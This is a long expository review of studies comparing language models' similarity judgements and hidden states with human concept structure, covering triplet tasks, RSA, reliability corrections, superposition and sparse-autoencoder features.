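The human maps agreed well, even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers came from Americans about two decades later. The feature map explained 96% of the variance in the triplet map and 84% in the rating map. The triplet and rating maps shared 72% of their variance.

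GPT-3's maps matched the human ones as follows:

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human triplets | Human pair ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's maps agreed less with one another than the human maps did. The maps from its feature lists and triplets shared 72% of their variance, compared with 96% for people. The map from its pair ratings explained less than half of the variance in either of the other two.

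Suresh and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 may lack the conceptual "core" that seems to guide people's answers across different tasks. One reason they suggest is that a language model computes a word's hidden state partly from the surrounding text, so a different question may produce a different arrangement of the same concepts.

The high percentages also warrant some caution. With 15 concepts in each group, exactly one of the two options belongs to the target word's group in about 52% of random triplets. A model can answer all of these by distinguishing reptiles from tools. In another 26%, neither option belongs to the target's group, and there may be no sensible answer. Asked whether a caiman or a tortoise is more similar to an anvil, two versions of GPT-3 chose the caiman. A map can therefore explain much of the variance by separating the two groups, and the arrangement within each group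 did look very different in GPT-3's triplet map.

### No stable structure, or a bad measurement?

The argument that GPT-3 has no stable structure rests on the assumption that all three tasks measure its concepts reasonably well. Ku and colleagues warn against this kind of assumption because performance depends on how the question is asked as well as on competence, the underlying ability. GPT-3 could have one structure that two of the tasks reveal and the pair ratings largely obscure.

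The results give some support for this. Only the pair ratings gave a map very unlike the human ones. GPT-3's triplets also explained more of the variance in people's feature lists (82%) than in its own (72%). That is easy to explain if GPT-3's feature lists were a noisy measurement of a fairly human-like structure, but would be odd if its concepts were arranged very differently from people's. The lists did contain errors, including the claim that anvils have wings.

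A rating also requires the model to produce a number, and language models are better at producing some numbers than others. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. A preference for common numbers could also distort similarity ratings.

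People, however, gave useful pair ratings without special help. Suresh and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This made the models' structures more human-like, but it improved agreement between tasks in only some of the models, and none came close to being as consistent across tasks as people were.

One can separate the two explanations by measuring how well each task agrees with itself. Suppose that r is the correlation between the similarities from two tasks, and that a and b are the correlations of each task with a repeat of itself. If the errors in the two tasks are unrelated, the correlation without those errors would be

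r / √(a × b)

Du and colleagues use a correction of this form when they compare models with people. In a hypothetical example, triplets and pair ratings correlate at 0.60. If the triplets have a self-correlation of 0.90 and the ratings only 0.45, the corrected value is 0.60 / √0.405 = 0.94, so the two tasks measure nearly the same structure. If both self-correlations are 0.90, the corrected value is 0.67, so the structures differ by more than noise can explain.

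Suresh and colleagues report high self-agreement for people's pair ratings (0.98) and feature lists (0.81), but give no such figures for GPT-3. Measuring its self-agreement would require repeating the questions with different wordings and item orders, because otherwise a model that always gave the same distorted answer would appear perfectly reliable.

Even if the measurement explanation is correct, it doesn't fully establish that the structure is stable. A structure that affects triplet choices but has little influence on ratings may exist in the network without guiding everything the model does with the same concepts. People who think that having a concept means using it consistently will count this as a failure, though those looking for a structure inside the network may not.

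### Newer models and explicit reasoning

GPT-3 is now several generations old, so its results are mainly of historical interest. Later studies of similarity judgements cover many more models. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 triplet judgements from each of 77 models and compared the resulting structures with human ones to find which features of a model's design and training predict a close match. This comparison can show whether newer models are more human-like on triplets, but a model's triplet judgements could become more human-like and still disagree with its pair ratings.

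Close agreement on individual ratings doesn't guarantee agreement on structure either. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models judged sentences, including sarcasm and Gen Z slang. GPT-4's judgements typically correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.90. When the researchers used RSA to compare the similarity structure of the judgements, models and people agreed substantially less, and less than people agreed with each other.

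The effect of reasoning before answering is less clear. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) varied the reasoning effort of several models deciding whether a rule applied to a case. More effort made no significant difference for most models and had modest effects for GPT-OSS and Sonnet. This suggests that much of the relevant knowledge is available without long reasoning, but applying a rule is a different task from judging similarity.

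Reasoning before answering could reduce careless similarity judgements, but it could also lead the model to compare the items in only one respect, such as what they are made of. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses separate odd-one-out prompts for immediate and step-by-step answers. By using both prompts with the same triplets, a researcher can see whether the dimensions change along with the choices.

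### Concepts derived from descriptions

The hidden states of a language model can be more stable than GPT-3's answers were. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description and predicts the word for it. The prompt gives some example descriptions with their words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". The researchers took the model's internal vector for this description as its representation of the concept "moon".

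Given a description of a concept and one example in the prompt, LLaMA3-70B produced the exact word for 79.5% of the THINGS concepts tested. With 24 examples, it did so for 89.5%. If the only example paired the description with a wrong word, the model copied the mistake, but it increasingly gave the right word as the researchers added correct examples for other concepts.

Xu and colleagues then computed similarity matrices for the concepts using different sets of examples, and compared each matrix with one based on 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 for matrices based on a single example and 0.97 for those based on 24. A language model can therefore arrange concepts in much the same way in different contexts.

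This weakens Suresh and colleagues' reason for expecting unstable concepts, but it doesn't contradict their main result, because Xu and colleagues changed the examples while keeping the task the same, and computed the similarities rather than taking them from the model's answers. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to four more inference tasks.

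The arrangement also matched human categories. Xu and colleagues assigned 90.6% of concepts to the correct THINGS category by comparing each concept with category prototypes. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, achieved 77.9%. The result shows that concepts in the same human category are close together. Because people supplied the categories, as in the study by Du and colleagues, it does not show that these are the only or best categories the similarities support.

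The match with individual human judgements was weaker. Similarities from LLaMA3-70B predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices, well below the upper limit of about 67%. Most of the difficulty came from choices that depended on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues point out that a model may not use these representations when it generates ordinary text. The reverse dictionary task requires the model to identify a concept from its description, which most sentences do not require.

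### Colour wheels and pitch helices

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of sensory stimuli presented only as text. A colour, for example, appeared as a hex code such as #FF0000, which specifies its amounts of red, green and blue. Each prompt included three pairs with human ratings, and the researchers averaged ten answers for each new pair.

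The best model's correlation with human data was 0.92 for pitch and 0.89 for both loudness and colour. It was 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel, and scaling GPT-3's pitch ratings produced the pitch helix.

GPT-3's pair ratings failed for reptiles and tools, but its ratings were useful at least for pitch, loudness and colour, where all three models had correlations above 0.6. The three rated examples may have helped by showing how to use the scale. Adding rated examples to the reptile and tool questions would test this.

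It is tempting to conclude that the models have something like human colour perception. But simple arithmetic on the hex codes can also produce a colour wheel. Each code gives three numbers from 0 to 255, so red is (255, 0, 0) and yellow is (255, 255, 0). The six main colours on the wheel are red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. The straight-line distances between their codes are as follows:

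| Steps apart on the wheel | Example | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red and yellow | 255 |
| 2 | Red and green | 361 |
| 3 | Red and cyan | 442 |

The distance increases with each step around the wheel, so a two-dimensional map of these six colours is a ring. A model that rated colours by the similarity of their codes would produce roughly the right shape even if it had learned nothing about how colours look.

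The pitch helix has a similar limitation. Before scaling the ratings, Marjieh and colleagues averaged the similarities of all pairs of notes separated by the same interval, so only the interval between two notes can affect their distance on the map. A model could therefore produce the helix just by having learned from text that nearby notes, and notes an octave apart, sound alike.

GPT-4's explanations of its ratings mentioned octaves and frequency ratios for pitch, and hue and brightness for colours. This is consistent with knowledge learned from text. But a plausible explanation may not describe how the model arrived at a rating, so the explanations are only weak evidence of that process.

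Other results also point to language as the source. GPT-4 had some training on images, but its advantage over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste. When it named colours in Russian, it used separate words for lighter and darker blue, as Russian speakers do, although it was given the same hex codes as in English.

Marjieh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how much information about perception one can extract from language, which is a reasonable interpretation. The judgements are structured like human perception, but this structure could come from learned facts, calculation or a more general internal representation of colour. To separate these explanations, one could describe colours without hex codes, for instance by naming familiar objects that have them, and check whether the judgements still form a colour wheel. If they do, the wheel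 must come from something other than arithmetic on the codes, though it could still come from text.

### Wording, order and context

Sensitivity to context is not always a fault, since people show it too. Tversky found that people rate the similarity of North Korea and China differently depending on which country comes first. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) tested eight models on pairs of countries in both orders. The ratings changed with the order, but the difference was statistically significant only for some combinations of model and temperature.

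In the odd-one-out task, order effects are easier to classify as errors, because the three items have the same role in the question. Three items have six possible orders, and a model that compares only the items should choose the same item in all six. Repeating a question in the same order can't detect order effects, because a model that always chose the first option would look perfectly consistent.

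The wording of the prompt matters because "similar" can mean different things. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which people chose words that often go together, such as cat and meow or dryer and lint, while language models chose things of the same type, such as cat and rat or dryer and dishwasher. The examples are too few to establish a general difference, but they show how two prompts could produce conflicting structures from the same knowledge of cats and rats if the model interprets "similar" differently in each.

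Du and colleagues expected prompt wording to have a negligible effect on their overall conclusions. But they also report that the language model's choices become more human-like when the image descriptions include more detail, such as colour and texture. A dimension can therefore appear or disappear depending on what the description includes.

Changing the task appears to affect the results much more than changing the examples, although the two studies compared here used different models and measures. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the correlation was still 0.80 (64% of the variance) when the number of examples fell from 120 to one. In the study by Suresh and colleagues, switching from triplets to pair ratings reduced the match with the human triplet map from 80% to 14%.

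A very low temperature also removes much of the information that SPoSE takes from the frequency of choices. If a model gives one answer a probability of 51% and another 49%, it will nearly always produce the first, just as it would with probabilities of 99% and 1%. Sampling at a higher temperature, or recording the probability of each answer where available, would preserve this information.

Before interpreting categories or dimensions from prompted judgements, a researcher should therefore make at least these checks:

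1. Repeat a sample of the questions with the items in every order, and measure how often the answer changes.
2. Reword the question without changing its meaning, fit the structure again and compare the two results.
3. Collect judgements about the same items with a second task, and correct the agreement for the reliability of each task.
4. Compare immediate answers with answers after reasoning.
5. Measure agreement within broad groups, such as among the reptiles, as well as over the whole set.

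The fifth check limits what the others can establish. If the split between reptiles and tools survives every change but the arrangement of the reptiles does not, the researcher has evidence for two categories and should not interpret the smaller branches of the tree.

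## Comparing a language model's judgements with its own hidden states

Many computations come between a word's hidden state and a model's answer, so the two need not agree. A model could have similar hidden states for "dog" and "wolf" and still pair "dog" with "leash" when asked. If a model's weights are public, researchers can check whether they agree by collecting both for the same words. Schiekiera and colleagues did this for eight models in a study that appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They knew of no earlier work that used RSA to compare a model's judgements with its own hidden states layer by layer.

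### Two ways of asking

The eight models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters and include versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. All are instruction-tuned, meaning they had extra training in following requests. The researchers used 5,000 common English nouns and two tasks, with over 17.5 million trials in total.

In forced choice, the model picked two of 16 candidates in each of 313 trials per cue noun. In free association, the model received only the cue and produced five single words. The researchers repeated this 126 times for each cue, with some randomness in the output. Both tasks yielded about 630 responses per cue.

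The models often broke the rules of forced choice, for instance by picking a word that was not on the list. On the first attempt, 85.3% of answers were valid. This rose to 96.2% after a corrective prompt and up to five more attempts.

In the forced-choice task, each cue has about 610 usable choices, all different words from the same list of 5,000. Two cues would share about 74 words by chance, so the researchers can measure whether the actual overlap is larger or smaller. In free association, the 630 responses to a cue contain only about 22 different words on average, while each model produced between 12,000 and 32,000 different words across all cues. Most pairs of unrelated cues share few or no responses, so the data can't show which pairs are slightly more alike.

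### From responses to similarities

The researchers entered the responses in a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response word. Models pick some words for almost any cue, and these say little about what the cue means. The researchers therefore reweighted the table with positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI):

PPMI(i, j) = max(0, log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))])

Here P(i, j) is the share of all responses that answer cue i with word j, P(i) is the share that answer cue i with any word, and P(j) is the share that answer any cue with word j.

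In forced choice, each candidate appears once per cue, so every count is 0 or 1, and the cues have nearly equal numbers of choices. The formula therefore simplifies to a weight of about log(1/q) for each choice, where q is the share of cues for which the model picked that word. A word that the model picks for half of all cues gets a weight of 0.7, and one that it picks for 1% gets 4.6.

The similarity of two cues is the cosine between their rows. Suppose the row for "dog" has a weight of 2 for "animal" and 4 for "leash", and the row for "wolf" has 2 for "animal" and 4 for "forest". The cosine is (2 × 2) / 20 = 0.2. If the cues instead shared the rarer choice, which has a weight of 4, the cosine would be (4 × 4) / 20 = 0.8.

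### Extracting the hidden states

The researchers extracted each noun's hidden states in four contexts:

- **Averaged:** 50 ordinary sentences from the web that contain the noun, with the hidden states averaged.
- **Meaning:** the question "What is the meaning of the word …?"
- **Forced-choice prompt:** the instructions for that task, without the candidates.
- **Free-association prompt:** the instructions for that task.

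Models process text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If a noun consisted of several tokens, the researchers averaged the tokens' hidden states. They then subtracted the average vector over all nouns and computed cosines.

This step, called mean-centring, can greatly change the results. If "dog" is (10, 1) and "spoon" is (10, −1), their cosine is 0.98, almost entirely because they share a large first number. If the average over all nouns is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine is −1. This correction matters more for some models than others. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found an average cosine of about 0.2 between the hidden states of different prompts in Llama and Mistral models, but about 0.8 in Pythia.

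### How closely they agree

Schiekiera and colleagues compared each model's hidden-state similarities with the similarities from each task and with three other references: FastText, BERT (an older language model), and a consensus of the other seven models, which averages their hidden-state similarities over all layers. The table shows the results averaged over models, contexts and layers.

| Reference | RSA correlation with hidden states | Share of variance | Overlap of the five nearest neighbours |
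|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 18% | 20% |
| Free association | 0.18 | 3% | 18% |
| FastText | 0.20 | 4% | 15% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 1% | 16% |
| Consensus of other models | 0.74 | 55% | 51% |

Forced choice therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in the hidden-state similarities. On average, only one of the five nearest neighbours that forced choice gives for a noun is also among its five nearest in the hidden states. That is an overlap of 20%, compared with 0.1% by chance.

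Free association looks much worse than forced choice when measured by correlation, but only slightly worse when measured by nearest neighbours. This may be because a few strong associations can identify a noun's closest neighbours but can't rank thousands of weakly related pairs.

The figure of 0.43 probably understates the connection, because forced choices contain noise. Each candidate appears only once per cue, at one place in one list, so the study can't measure how much a choice depends on the other candidates or their order. Repeating the task with new lists would be useful for measuring the reliability of the similarities. If the new similarities correlated at 0.60 with the first set, correcting for this would raise 0.43 to 0.43 / √0.60 = 0.56.

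### Small models and numbers

The gap between answers and hidden states can be much larger in small models. *Cat, Rat, Meow* tested 32 models on 2,539 word triplets, each with a cue and two options. For each triplet, the researchers recorded the model's answer and the option whose hidden state had the higher cosine similarity to the cue's, then compared each with the majority choice of human raters. The table shows how often each matched the human choice for some of the instruction-tuned models, using the best layer for the hidden states. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

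| Model | Hidden states | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |

The smallest models have human-like similarities in their hidden states but cannot reproduce them in their answers. Poor answers are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a structure. This supports the view that GPT-3's pair ratings of reptiles and tools were a poor measure of its concept structure, though GPT-3 is much larger than these models and did better on triplets.

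The equal scores for the larger models do not show that their answers follow their hidden states. If the answers and the hidden states each match the human majority on 82% of triplets, they could still disagree with each other on up to 36%, because they may miss different triplets. Comparing them on each triplet would show how often they agree.

*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that when language models judge how similar two numbers are, their answers reflect both closeness in value and overlap in digits. For example, 99 and 100 are close in value but share no digits, while 100 and 700 are far apart but share two. The researchers then fitted linear probes, simple formulas that predict a property from a network's activations, to Llama-3.1-8B's vectors for numbers. One probe recovered closeness in value and another recovered overlap in digits, so both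 are also represented inside the model.

The probes had 4,096 parameters. The researchers trained them on 9,500 examples and tested them on 250,000, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the results. But the researchers chose the two properties in advance, and a probe can recover information that the model does not use to answer.

### One model's structure or a common one?

A model's choices could match its hidden states because they reflect how that particular model organises nouns, or because all language models organise nouns in much the same way, in which case any model's choices would match those hidden states.

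The consensus results suggest that the second explanation accounts for most of the agreement. Averaging the hidden states of seven of the eight models gives a better estimate of the eighth's hidden-state similarities (0.74) than asking the eighth more than 1.5 million forced-choice questions (0.43). All eight are instruction-tuned models of similar size, so this advantage might be smaller for a model with unusual training.

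Schiekiera and colleagues tested whether similarities from forced choice and free association help predict hidden-state similarity beyond what the consensus predicts. Their baseline regression used FastText, BERT and the consensus as predictors, and the full regression added the similarities from the two tasks. They fitted both regressions to pairs of nouns from a training set of 4,000 and tested them on all 499,500 pairs of the remaining 1,000. They used raw counts for this test because PPMI weights would have leaked information about the test nouns into the training data.

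The average R² was 0.569 for the baseline and 0.587 for the full version, a gain of 0.018. This is smaller than the stated gain of 0.022 for forced choice alone; the stated gain for free association is 0.002. The full version could gain less than forced choice alone because adding a predictor can slightly reduce accuracy on new data, but the figures may also be averages over different sets of results. Without mean-centring, the full version gains 0.010, which is more than the combined gains from forced choice (0.004) and free association (almost nothing).

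With mean-centring, adding forced choice to the baseline raises the variance explained by about two percentage points. The baseline leaves about 43% unexplained, so forced choice accounts for only 4 or 5% of that remainder. This is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.2 with what the baseline misses, compared with 0.43 before taking the baseline into account.

The gain varies widely. It was large for Gemma with averaged sentences (0.159), but the consensus is a weaker baseline there, which leaves more room for Gemma's choices to improve on it. The consensus has a mean correlation of 0.57 for averaged sentences, compared with about 0.80 in the other three contexts.

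Even the small average gain may not be specific to the model. The consensus gives every layer of every other model the same weight, and a more careful average might predict the hidden states better. The regression also omits other models' choices. If Llama's choices predicted Gemma's hidden states as well as Gemma's own choices do, the gain would reflect structure the models share that the consensus missed.

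The researchers have separate evidence that the choices differ between models. They trained a classifier to identify a model from how similar one noun was to 1,000 others, judging by the model's responses. On nouns outside the training set, the classifier was right 99.96% of the time for forced choice and at most 58.7% for free association. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The differences in forced choices may come from answering habits, such as a preference for certain words, rather than from the hidden states.

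In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a better test for a related question. They asked 21 models which of two nearly identical sentences was more grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers might match its own probabilities better than a very different model's probabilities simply because the two models know different things. They therefore included very similar models, such as models that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

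They then calculated how well each model's answers predicted every model's probabilities. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities. After accounting for this similarity, a model's answers had no advantage in predicting its own probabilities. The result concerns grammar and probabilities rather than word similarity and hidden states, so it doesn't refute Schiekiera and colleagues.

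The same design would work for their data. Pairing each of the eight sets of choices with each of the eight sets of hidden states gives 64 combinations, eight of which match a model's choices with its own hidden states. If the choices and hidden states agree more in those eight than the similarity between the models' hidden states would predict, the choices contain information about the individual model. The test would be stronger if it included nearly identical models.

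Training a model to report on itself may also change the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on models' access to their own states as mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The eight models in the similarity study had no training in reporting on themselves.

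### Layers, contexts and words

The correlation with forced choice averages 0.43, but for individual models and contexts it ranges from 0.08 for Qwen with averaged sentences to 0.55 for Gemma with the forced-choice prompt.

Across all models, the correlation is 0.35 for averaged sentences, 0.43 for the question about meaning and 0.46 for each of the two task prompts. The free-association prompt does as well as the forced-choice prompt, even though the latter matches the task. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that a short prompt about a single word puts the model in a "meaning-focused" mode. Averaging over fifty ordinary sentences also mixes a word's different senses, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money.

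The best layer also depends on the context. With the task prompts, agreement with forced choice peaks at layers 10 and 11. With averaged sentences, the reported peak is layer 42, but only Gemma has that many layers, so the average there is Gemma's result alone, and Gemma has the strongest agreement of the models. The nearest neighbours are better evidence that the best layer changes with context, with peaks around layer 23 for averaged sentences and mostly between layers 8 and 12 for the other contexts.

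The best layer also varies between models. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, agreement with people rose fairly steadily through the first two-thirds of one OpenELM model but had two peaks in a small Gemma model.

The correlation between forced choice and hidden states also rises with word frequency, from 0.37 for the rarest third of the nouns to 0.44 for the middle third and 0.47 for the most common third. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to more reliable choices for common words. But rare words are also more likely to be split into several tokens, and an average over those tokens may represent the word poorly. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that tokenization and the choice of layer can both change a model's similarity structure substantially.

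Different formulas can suggest different trends in the same network. According to *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, straight-line distances between the hidden states of different prompts generally grow from layer to layer, while the average cosines in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* hardly change. The vectors could simply be getting longer, so growing distances alone don't show that the network is gradually separating the prompts.

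The eight models have 286 layers in total, which makes 1,144 combinations of layer and context, so it is easy to find a high correlation by searching. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that reporting the best of many comparisons inflates agreement even between unrelated networks, and that the inflation is greater for deeper networks because they have more layers to search. The averages in the table above avoid this problem. *Cat, Rat, Meow* used the best layer, but with 2,539 triplets the best of 100 layers performing at chance would score only about 53%, so searching can't explain scores near 80%.

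### What a correlation between matrices can hide

Most pairs of words are unrelated, and these pairs dominate the correlation. The 5,000 nouns form about 12.5 million pairs, of which at most 0.2% link a noun to one of its five nearest neighbours. Two matrices could differ on nearly all of these neighbour pairs and still have a high correlation. Neighbour overlap is therefore a useful second measure, especially when the goal is to recover small categories.

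A single broad property can also produce much of the agreement. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compared language models' word vectors with human odd-one-out choices and traced the match to concreteness, which separates words such as "table" from words such as "idea". If concreteness accounted for 43% of the variance in both the forced-choice and the hidden-state similarities, and the remaining variance was unrelated, the correlation would be 0.43 even though the choices would reveal only one property of the hidden states.

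Schiekiera and colleagues' results within categories make such an extreme case unlikely. They recalculated the correlations using only pairs from the same category, such as two animals or two feelings. Forced choice gave higher correlations than free association in 20 of 21 categories. The difference was largest for abstract words, at 0.32 for words about thought, compared with 0.10 for food. For words about quantities, the remaining category, the two tasks tied at about 0.50, above the overall average for forced choice. The agreement therefore extends beyond the broad split between concrete and abstract words, at least in some categories.

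Some measures of agreement are above zero even for unrelated networks. Gröger and colleagues show that several common measures increase with the number of activations per layer, because wide layers offer more chances for accidental matches. They correct for this by shuffling the items in one network many times and counting only agreement above what shuffling produces. After shuffling, the average Pearson correlation between two similarity matrices is zero, and the average overlap of k neighbours among n items is k/(n − 1), which is the source of the 0.1% above.

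Some researchers believe that networks represent items more similarly as they grow, even if one network processes images and another text. When Gröger and colleagues applied this correction, the trend largely disappeared in measures of overall structure. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but no longer in how far apart those neighbours were.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that only neighbourhoods converge. It compared vision and language models and found that their large-scale relations also match, though the match weakened at both scales when the test required closer agreement in distances. Networks may therefore rank similarities in the same order but differ in how large they are. If so, a consensus of other models is a safer guide to the order of a model's similarities than to their exact values, and a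 cut-off that yields sensible categories in one model may not do so in another.

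## Checking against features found inside the network

The next step is to compare each recovered dimension with individual features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found in the hidden states. This comparison is useful because a correlation between whole matrices can hide which properties they share, and because superposition can distort the similarities between hidden states.

### Shared features and overlapping directions

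Suppose that the hidden state h is a sum of feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, and that h′ is another hidden state with strengths z′. If every direction has length 1, the dot product is

h · h′ = Σᵢ zᵢz′ᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ zᵢz′ⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The first sum covers the features that both items have. The second adds a term for each pair of different features, one from each item, whose directions are not at right angles. A layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. Under superposition there are more features than that, so some of these terms can't be zero.

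The smallest example has three features in a plane, with 120 degrees between their directions. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5.

| Features of the item | Hidden state | Dot product with direction 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | (1, 0) | 1 |
| {2} | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |
| {3} | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 |
| {1, 2} | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| {1, 3} | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 |
| {2, 3} | (−1, 0) | −1 |

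Items {1} and {2} share no features, and their similarity is −0.5. Items {1, 2} and {2, 3} share feature 2, but their similarity is also −0.5, because the shared feature contributes 1 and the other three feature pairs contribute −0.5 each. All six hidden states have length 1, so the cosine similarities are the same.

Even the full matrix can't show which items have one feature and which have two. The six points form a regular hexagon, and turning it by 60 degrees puts every item with one feature where an item with two features was, but leaves the set of similarities unchanged.

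A unit in the next layer could still detect feature 1, because the last column of the table is positive for exactly the three items that have it. The unit would compute the dot product in that column and ignore negative results. This works because no item has all three features, whose directions sum to (0, 0). Superposition can thus distort the similarities between items while leaving their features readable, as long as each item has only a few.

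### The effect on RSA

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what this does to comparisons between two networks. They write the dot product above as zᵀGz′, where G is a table of the overlaps between every two feature directions. If two networks a and b encode the same features, and the features are independent and vary equally, the RSA correlation over many items approaches

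r = Tr(GₐG_b) / √[Tr(Gₐ²) Tr(G_b²)]

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula is the cosine between the two tables of overlaps, and the items' features no longer appear in it. If each network arranges n features in m dimensions at random, r is about m / (m + n). With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, two networks that encode exactly the same features would have a correlation of only 0.09.

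Simulations with 1,000 known features matched the formula closely. In further simulations, pairs of networks shared only some of their features. Some of these pairs had higher RSA scores than a pair with identical features, because the networks with identical features compressed them into fewer dimensions. Ranking networks by RSA can therefore give a different order from ranking them by shared features.

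Liu and colleagues propose to fix this by recovering the features first and comparing those. In simulations where the features were sparse enough to recover, SAEs trained on the true features brought the agreement back to nearly 1, and SAEs trained only on the activations came close to that.

They also compared layers of two real vision networks, CLIP and DINO, in 630 pairings. In most, SAE features from one network predicted the other's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence than the simulations. The researchers trained each pair of SAEs together and rewarded them for rebuilding each network's activations from the other's, so some improvement was likely even without superposition. The test also included no language models.

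The same formula can describe a single language model and its own answers. Suppose a model judged similarity purely by shared features, with no influence from overlapping directions. G_b is then a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and r is about √[m / (m + n)], or 0.30 for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions. So a modest correlation, like the 0.43 that Schiekiera and colleagues found for forced choice, is poor evidence that a model's answers ignore its features.

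But assuming random directions is probably too pessimistic for real language models. In the same study, a consensus of seven models' hidden states correlated at 0.74 with the eighth's. That would be surprising if each model had arranged many equally important features at random. Training on similar text may lead to similar arrangements, or a few strong features may dominate the similarities in all eight models.

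### Recovering human categories from active features

If overlapping directions distort cosines, counting shared SAE features might give a better measure of similarity. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether these counts match human categories more closely. They used lists of category members, such as "hawk" and "penguin" for birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. Participants in those experiments also judged how typical each member was. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

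The researchers put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and took the hidden states at the word's tokens. They then calculated two similarities for each pair of words. The first was the cosine between the hidden states. The second used the SAE features active at those tokens, dividing the number active for both words by the number active for either. If "robin" activates 80 features and "hawk" activates 70, with 50 in common, the second similarity is 50 / (80 + 70 − 50) = 0.5.

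The researchers then gave a clustering program the number of categories and used it to sort the words into groups. They measured agreement with the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The table gives the score at the best layer. Most models have several SAEs, which differ in the number of features and in how many are active at once.

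| Model | Cosine of hidden states | Overlap of active SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.379 to 0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.391 to 0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.367 to 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.357 to 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.271 to 0.444 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.217 to 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.295 to 0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

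The score is 0.421 for the study's main SAE, which has about 16,000 features for Gemma 3 270M. SAE overlap beat the cosine for only four of the 35 SAEs, all on the three largest Gemma models. Each score is the best over many layers, so gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 mean little, but the gap of 0.13 for Llama is harder to dismiss.

Neither cosines nor SAE features captured typicality. The researchers ranked the members of each category by their similarity to the category's name and compared the ranking with people's. For both measures, the correlations were close to zero for most categories. The two measures' rankings correlated better with each other than with people's, though far from perfectly.

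Liu and colleagues were concerned with features that two networks share, not with human categories, so these results don't refute their work. A model may organise words differently from people, in which case even an accurate list of its features would score badly. The overlap measure also ignores how strong a feature is. If the "bird" feature is very active for "robin" and barely active for "kite", both words count as having it. Taking the cosine between the two words' lists of feature strengths would show how much of the gap comes from discarding this information.

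### What happens to a shovel when it is yellow

Bolik and colleagues suspected that the sets of active features were themselves unreliable. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add features without removing those for "shovel". They tested this by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and checking each time which features were active on the noun's own tokens.

Typically, 20% to 60% of the features active for the bare noun became inactive after the change. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network. In simulations with known features, SAEs with enough features mostly passed the same test, so failure isn't inevitable. One exception is an SAE that always keeps a fixed number of features active, because it can add a feature only by dropping another.

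The cause is unclear. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, so the network may already have finished using them. On the noun itself, most of the previously active features had fallen to around zero rather than becoming strongly negative. Another possibility is that the adjective changes how the model represents the noun, in which case the SAE is capturing a real change and the expectation was wrong.

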